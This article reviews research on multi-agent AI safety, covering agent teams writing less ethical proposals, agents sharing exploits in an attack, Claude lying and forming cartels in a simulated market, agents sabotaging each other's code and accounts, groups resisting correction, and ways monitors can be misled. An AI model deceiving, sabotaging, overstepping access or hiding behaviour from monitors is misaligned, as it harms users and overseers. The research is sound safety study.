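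The adjustment may slightly underrate the swarm. The swarm spent some of its 27 million tokens searching outside the core, and its members may have been good at choosing where to look. They also built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A better control would give independent agents the same budget and let them search anywhere.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in its August 2026 article *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that coordination may matter more in a real attack than in a search for separate flaws. Many agents can act before defenders respond, and an agent that finds a weakness can tell another where to look for a similar one. Agents in the Hugging Face attack shared exploits in this way, but nobody has measured how much less they would have achieved working separately.

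### Consultancies and software teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between a single agent and a team with assigned roles. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. No attacker was involved, and in the main experiment no agent had a harmful role.

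Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy. The researchers based them on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and in its data, poorer customers and some minority groups appear to bring in the most revenue through late fees and refinancing. In the team, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal. Because both setups involved role-playing, it is less likely that role-playing alone caused any difference between them.

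Seven language models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics score measured agreement with principles from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics.

Part of the gap came from refusals, which counted as highly ethical. When an agent working alone refused, there was no harmful proposal, but when one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The effect resembles the first calculation with seven agents, except that one willing agent is not quite enough, since the director still has to write the proposal. When Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals explained only about 22% of the original gap.

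People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also scored the single agents' work higher for ethics, at an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' work. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal. But their instructions told them to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so cautious wording should have had little effect on the scores.

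The business scores are less informative because any proposal that switched to a "more ethical problem" lost points under the scoring guide. Part of the measured trade-off between business and ethics therefore came from the scoring rules.

### Where the ethical requirement got lost

In the two software tasks, a project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved one another's code. One task was to recommend news articles that would get many views while limiting misinformation, but the false articles tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on a limited budget. Teams again did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

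In one pair of runs on the news task, false articles made up 20% of the single agent's recommendations and 88% of the team's. One member of the team wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that gave the highest rank to the articles most likely to be false.

This may have been an ordinary bug. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of ability can also produce unethical results, and a single agent could reverse a ranking by mistake. But an agent that has just written the promise is more likely to notice that the code breaks it.

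Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, usually considered only those jobs, and requirements that the manager left out of the instructions tended to disappear. Second, agents that raised ethical concerns failed to change the result. In the consultancy, their colleagues ignored them. In one software run, a programmer that had its own, more balanced method approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation.

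These explanations fit divided labour and mutual influence, but the researchers did not test them by giving every agent the full task or blocking messages between them. More computation is another possible explanation. The single programmer got extra iterations to make up for its larger job, but Shen and colleagues describe no similar adjustment for the consultancy.

In the software results, a single Opus 4.1 agent scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85. If each extra agent only added another chance to go wrong, the score should have kept falling as the team grew, so extra chances alone explain these results poorly. With the newer Opus 4.5, however, the score did fall as teams grew.

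### How far the result extends to other models

The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 on two kinds of task but not on the third. The table gives the teams' ethics score minus the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

On the news task, a better model improved both single agents and teams by about 0.21, so teams still did worse than single agents by the same margin.

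Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap. GPT-4.1 did not, because its single agents already scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini's teams did worse on business than its single agents, partly because they often failed to send emails in the right format. Claude's constitution is a strange standard for OpenAI's models, so Shen and colleagues also scored the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification. They found a difference in only some scenarios.

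An earlier version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The "can be" in the later title fits the evidence better. Teams running on some models did worse in realistic tasks, and the Opus 4.5 results are a good reason not to assume that teams generally lose 2.92 points.

### Knowledge that stays with one agent

A group can also fail when every member is honest and wants the right answer. Anthropic tested this with a hidden profile, a task psychologists use to study groups of people. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, and could discuss the choice before voting. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while those favouring the better one were split among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't.

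A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups running on the other models in only 17% to 36%. Most groups did worse than a coin toss would have, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice.

Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination, since the agents had the same objective. The test did not involve ethics, but a safety warning could be lost in the same way. For example, the other agents may have already agreed to release a program when only the reviewer has seen evidence that it leaks data. To stop the release, the reviewer has to realise that this evidence is decisive, and the others have to believe it.

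Making agents trust one another more is not a safe remedy, because it would help in the hidden-profile test but hurt when one agent is lying. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent make decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that a scout might lie, but it could have found the liar by comparing their overlapping reports. In a task about choosing routes, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy even at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

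### One bad member

In the test with four scouts, one liar misled a single listener. Two other studies measured how much one bad member damages a whole group, and the damage depended mainly on how much the group let that member do.

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five honest ones. The honest models were small and specialised, all built on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers made the sixth model malicious by prompting it, giving it one of two kinds of training, or shifting its activations along a persona vector. They then had the models work together on ten tests of safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following.

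The worst losses came from routing, in which a program sends each question to one model. Average performance fell by as much as 35% with one router and 22% with the other. In two methods where the models read and responded to one another's answers, the worst average losses were 5% and 7%. When the models averaged their predictions for each next word, average performance did not fall.

The bad member did the most damage where the members did not interact and the router gave it some of the questions to answer alone. Discussion seems to have reduced the effect of its answers, though not always. With one discussion method, a model with a malicious prompt cut the group's accuracy on a school mathematics test from 66.7% to 38.3%. On some other tests, the group's score rose after the malicious model joined, so the individual figures should be read with caution.

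Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, found much larger effects in groups that share a resource. Four agents fished the same waters for up to 12 rounds, and in some runs one of them was uncooperative. Depending on the run, it took as much as it could, lied, threatened the others, punished them, moved first to limit their choices, or took extra out of panic. The table gives the average number of rounds before the fish ran out.

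| Model | Four cooperative agents | One uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues write that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, but this was true only of groups running on the two GPT models. Groups on Mistral 7B used up the resource in the first round, with or without a bad member.

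In one of the plans it followed, the uncooperative agent openly took 25 units a round until nothing was left. This could ruin the group even if the other three agents never broke a rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the uncooperative agent corrupted them. Openly greedy agents were among the quickest to cause a collapse, while those that lied let the resource last longer. A limit on each agent's catch would stop the greedy agent without any need to work out its intentions.

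Bad members can also hurt the group's own goal. In a further test by Shen and colleagues, some consultancies mixed ordinary agents with agents told to ignore ethics. Even a few agents with that instruction lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in business value.

### Single-model failures repeated

Much of this evidence fits a simpler view, that a group mostly repeats the failures of the model it runs on. The routing losses clearly fit this view, since they came from one bad model answering questions badly. So does a group of seven agents in which each has its own 5% chance of complying. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, too, the damage from one unsound agent showed no clear trend with team size.

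The view also explains part of the Hugging Face attack. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Agents that were already misbehaving may have met on the board and found a justification there for what they were doing.

If the model causes a group's failure, retraining the model should fix the group, and sometimes it has. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic blamed training meant to improve Claude's business performance and resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared once the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. In another example, Shen and colleagues' consultancy gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5.

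The simpler view doesn't easily explain why models that almost always succeeded alone on the hidden-profile test usually failed together. It also can't explain why, on the news task, teams of Opus 4.5 agents remained as far behind single Opus 4.5 agents as before. The view seems mostly right about whether agents are willing to do harm, but mostly wrong about failures that depend on which agents know what or on many agents using one resource.

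### Groups that correct their members

Groups can also repair a failure, though sometimes only after it has done damage. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each convert the same software into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. In runs with every model it tested, agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. They disabled accounts and planted malicious programs, although nobody had given them a hostile role. A single agent with one of these instructions would have had no other agents to come into conflict with.

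With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end at all. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to settle the matter. Some Mythos runs reached a truce only after one agent had won by force and then given up its advantage.

In *Among Us*, the models could also vote to exclude a suspicious member before working together. The vote restored much of the lost performance, and an outside supervisor that removed the lowest-scoring models did slightly better. Across both defences, groups recovered about 95% of their original performance overall, but only 89% on a test of whether they refused unsuitable requests.

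The supervisor's success is partly misleading. On one coding test, a group without a malicious member scored 64.3%, while a group with a malicious member and a supervisor scored up to 87.9%. The supervisor must also have been excluding weak honest models, which would improve any group. Yang and colleagues report no test of the supervisor on an all-honest group, so the recovery rate doesn't measure how well the supervisor detects malice.

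Shared information may be a simpler protection. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post, describes an attempt to build a simulated company whose agents would gradually lose sight of the truth. Several early versions didn't drift, because the serious evidence was too visible or because every role could read the same document. The writer treated these runs as badly designed tests, but the runs also suggest that operators should give every agent the evidence and the full set of requirements. A blog post about one simulated company is thin support for this.

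### Testing the group

Tests of single agents can miss these failures even when they measure the single agent correctly. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a developer who tests it 500 times has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the Hugging Face message board, then run on that model independently, the chance that at least one misbehaves is about 70%. More single-agent runs would reveal that risk, but they would not reproduce failures that involve several agents, such as an ignored warning, a flooded queue or a conflict over shared code.

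Few developers publish tests of groups of agents. Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports that companies release with new models. One was a set of basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena. He also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, which found that a group can fail to accept correction from people even when each agent in it accepts correction.

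Anderson recommends that a monitor always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different company. Otherwise, whatever misleads the agents may mislead the monitor too, though even models from different companies may share some weaknesses. He also warns against relying on an additional AI judge during training, because agents that gain from bad behaviour may learn to hide it from the judge.

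The Gradient Institute, which wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government, uses the term "single-agent evaluation gap" for behaviour that appears only when agents interact. It recommends testing the whole system before release and throughout its use. It also warns that agents may each check their own part while none checks the final result against what the user asked for, which is how Shen and colleagues' news team failed.

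Its main practical proposal is the structured handoff, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In its example, a travel-booking agent receives a vague request and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have prompted the agent to ask. A required field for safety limits might have shown every programmer the news team's misinformation target. But a form doesn't show whether an agent has filled in a field truthfully, so it protects better against forgetting than against deception.

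The institute also suggests recording how each agent interpreted the messages it received, and considering whether the job needs autonomous agents at all. These measures may not be enough against a bad member that hides its aims. In the published version of their study, Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that defences based on language models caught some kinds of uncooperative behaviour but largely missed others.

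Who can apply these safeguards depends on who controls the agents. The institute distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all the agents can require forms, mix models and test the whole team. When its agents meet strangers' agents on the open internet, it can apply these safeguards only to its own agents, and it cannot test in advance the group they will join.
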